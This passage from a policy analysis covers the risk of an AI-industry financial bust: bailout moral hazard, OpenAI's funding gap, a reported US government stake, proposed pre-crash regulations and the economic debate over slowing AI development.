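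A rescue also rewards risk-taking. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has a 40 percent chance of being worth $16 billion and a 60 percent chance of being worth $4 billion. It is worth $8.8 billion on average, so a sensible company doesn't build it. If the company expects the government to cover half of any loss, its average profit is $0.6 billion, so it builds, and taxpayers lose $1.8 billion on average.

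A single rescue would be affordable. OpenAI's funding gap to 2030 is about $100 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent of a year's US output. The larger cost would come from Oracle, CoreWeave and the next lab expecting to be rescued too.

Public money for AI firms could earn a poor return, though the firms might call it an investment. The Fed took more than a decade to sell the assets it acquired when it rescued the bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and earned about 1 percent a year, less than inflation. AI chips would be worse to hold for that long because they lose value every year.

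Open Markets Institute worries most about what it calls a "lucky recession", in which an outside shock such as the war with Iran arrives before AI disappoints. AI firms could then present themselves as victims of the shock. US airlines had a better claim to be victims after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress helped them, but most of the large ones still went bankrupt or sold themselves to rivals within several years.

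### Saving the service without saving the owners

A government can protect customers while letting shareholders lose their money. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court-appointed administrator used public money to keep gas and electricity flowing to its roughly 1.6 million customers until a competitor bought the business. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors and took it through bankruptcy. The factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost almost everything and taxpayers lost about $11 billion.

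Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI firms but would require firms that receive any relief to give something in return, such as shares for the public. Ramzanali also proposes that governments buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. That could keep useful research going when companies cut it. However, the government would have to replace the chips within several years, so a cheap purchase would commit it to a regular expense.

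The Open Markets Institute wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies in a fire sale. A ban would protect competition later but put AI services at some risk now, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the buyers best able to take over quickly. Regulators could reduce that risk by letting one of the giants run a failed lab's models temporarily while a court looks for another owner.

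### The reported government stake in OpenAI

In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly in talks about taking a stake, but the details were still open (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give the US government 5 percent of their shares, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The *Irish Times* described those talks as early (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026), and Wang (2026, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*) cautioned that the report had not been independently verified.

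Altman has argued publicly that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains with the public. The talks are known only from press reports, none of which describes an agreed deal.

The reported plan differs from a bailout because OpenAI would hand over shares rather than receive money. At the $840 billion valuation that Open Markets Institute gave for March 2026, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42 billion, or about 0.1 percent of the federal debt. The effect on incentives could matter more, because a government that owns part of a lab loses money if it regulates the lab strictly or lets it fail.

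### Rules that act before a bust

| Weakness | Proposed measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commitments | Public disclosure of all data-centre financing | Reveals the danger without reducing it |
| Circular deals | Ban on suppliers buying shares in their customers | Could cause the failure it is meant to prevent |
| Concentrated lending | Limits on exposure to one source of rent | Lending may move to less regulated funds |
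| Job losses | Higher unemployment benefits | Adds some demand while inflation is high |
| Exposed pensions | Keeping pension funds out of data-centre securities | Leaves out ordinary shares, where most losses would fall |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to defend. Ramzanali would ban large debt deals that hide where the money came from, and stop listed companies from leaving debts they have shifted elsewhere out of their reports. The BIS notes that borrowers may pledge the same asset to more than one lender. A public register of data-centre loans could reduce this risk by letting lenders check whether an asset is already pledged.

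Ramzanali proposes that Congress ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers if such deals help cause a crash. Chipmakers would then pay their spare profits to shareholders, who could still invest in AI through more varied portfolios. But a ban imposed after a crash would come too late to prevent it, and an immediate ban would cut off this funding to OpenAI while it is struggling to raise money. A milder rule could require each supplier to report how much of its revenue comes from customers it has funded, so that investors could judge how much demand comes from customers it hasn't funded.

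Limits on lending work only if regulators also check whose payments the borrower relies on. International rules generally stop a bank from risking more than a quarter of its core capital on one borrower or a connected group. An insurer or fund may hold the bonds of four data centres with different owners, and lose on all of them if the same lab rents all four and stops paying.

*Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests making pension funds sell securities that depend on data centres, or holding the funds' managers to stricter legal duties. Forced sales in a falling market would lock in losses. The requirement to sell would also apply to bonds that Meta has promised to back, as well as to much weaker ones.

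For American savers, the more urgent policy choice may be whether to allow new risks into their retirement accounts. A 2025 executive order aims to open workplace retirement accounts to private funds. The Open Markets Institute counts 70 million workers with $12.5 trillion in such accounts, so moving 5 percent of that money would put $625 billion into investments that are hard to sell in a crisis. In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, Scherer criticizes regulators for loosening safeguards when they should be tightening them.

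Ramzanali also proposes more generous unemployment insurance and a modern version of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. Benefits have an advantage over rate cuts because they go straight to people who have lost their jobs, and the spending stops when they find work. Paying a million people $500 a week for 26 weeks would cost $13 billion, far less than OpenAI's funding gap.

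Governments could also stop encouraging overinvestment. About 40 states subsidise data centres, by Ramzanali's count, and Missouri waives all state and local sales tax on a project that invests $25 million and creates just ten jobs. Ending such subsidies would cost the Treasury nothing and slow data-centre construction a little.

The most drastic proposal is to ban companies from owning both AI models and data centres. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash* compares this to the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the Depression. The ban could make the cloud market fairer, but it would also separate Google's AI lab from the business that can best afford to fund it.

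### Slower AI and fixed payments

Some AI researchers and lab leaders want development to slow down so that safety work can catch up. The labs' contracts make that expensive. Paying Anthropic's commitments over five years would take about $165 billion a year, more than twice its revenue in late 2026. If revenue grew 50 percent a year, it would pass that figure in a little over two years. A one-year halt in growth would delay that by a year, but the payment dates would not change.

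People who oppose a slowdown also say the whole economy now depends on the spending. Sacks ended his warning about recession with "We can't afford to go backwards." Opponents also argue that China, only months behind, would catch up. If only American labs paused for a year, they could lose customers permanently.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that debt makes caution more necessary. A lab that needs money by a certain date has a reason to cut testing short, and a government that relies on data-centre spending for growth has a reason to allow it. They can also argue that a pause might cost the labs less revenue than expected. A limit on training new models would leave existing ones on sale, and those sales could still grow because most workers use AI for only a small part of their jobs. Training is also one of the labs' largest costs, so if every lab slowed down, each could spend less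 without falling behind the others.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether rivals abroad would slow down too and how much of the labs' growth depends on new models. Even a well-designed limit would leave the labs owing rent on data centres they had ordered when they expected faster growth.

Slowing AI by law would also strengthen the case for a bailout, because firms could blame the government for their losses. The Open Markets Institute already expects them to blame regulators for data-centre delays and missed revenue targets. Governments could weaken that claim by announcing any limits before the labs sign their next leases, so that the labs know the risk when they sign.
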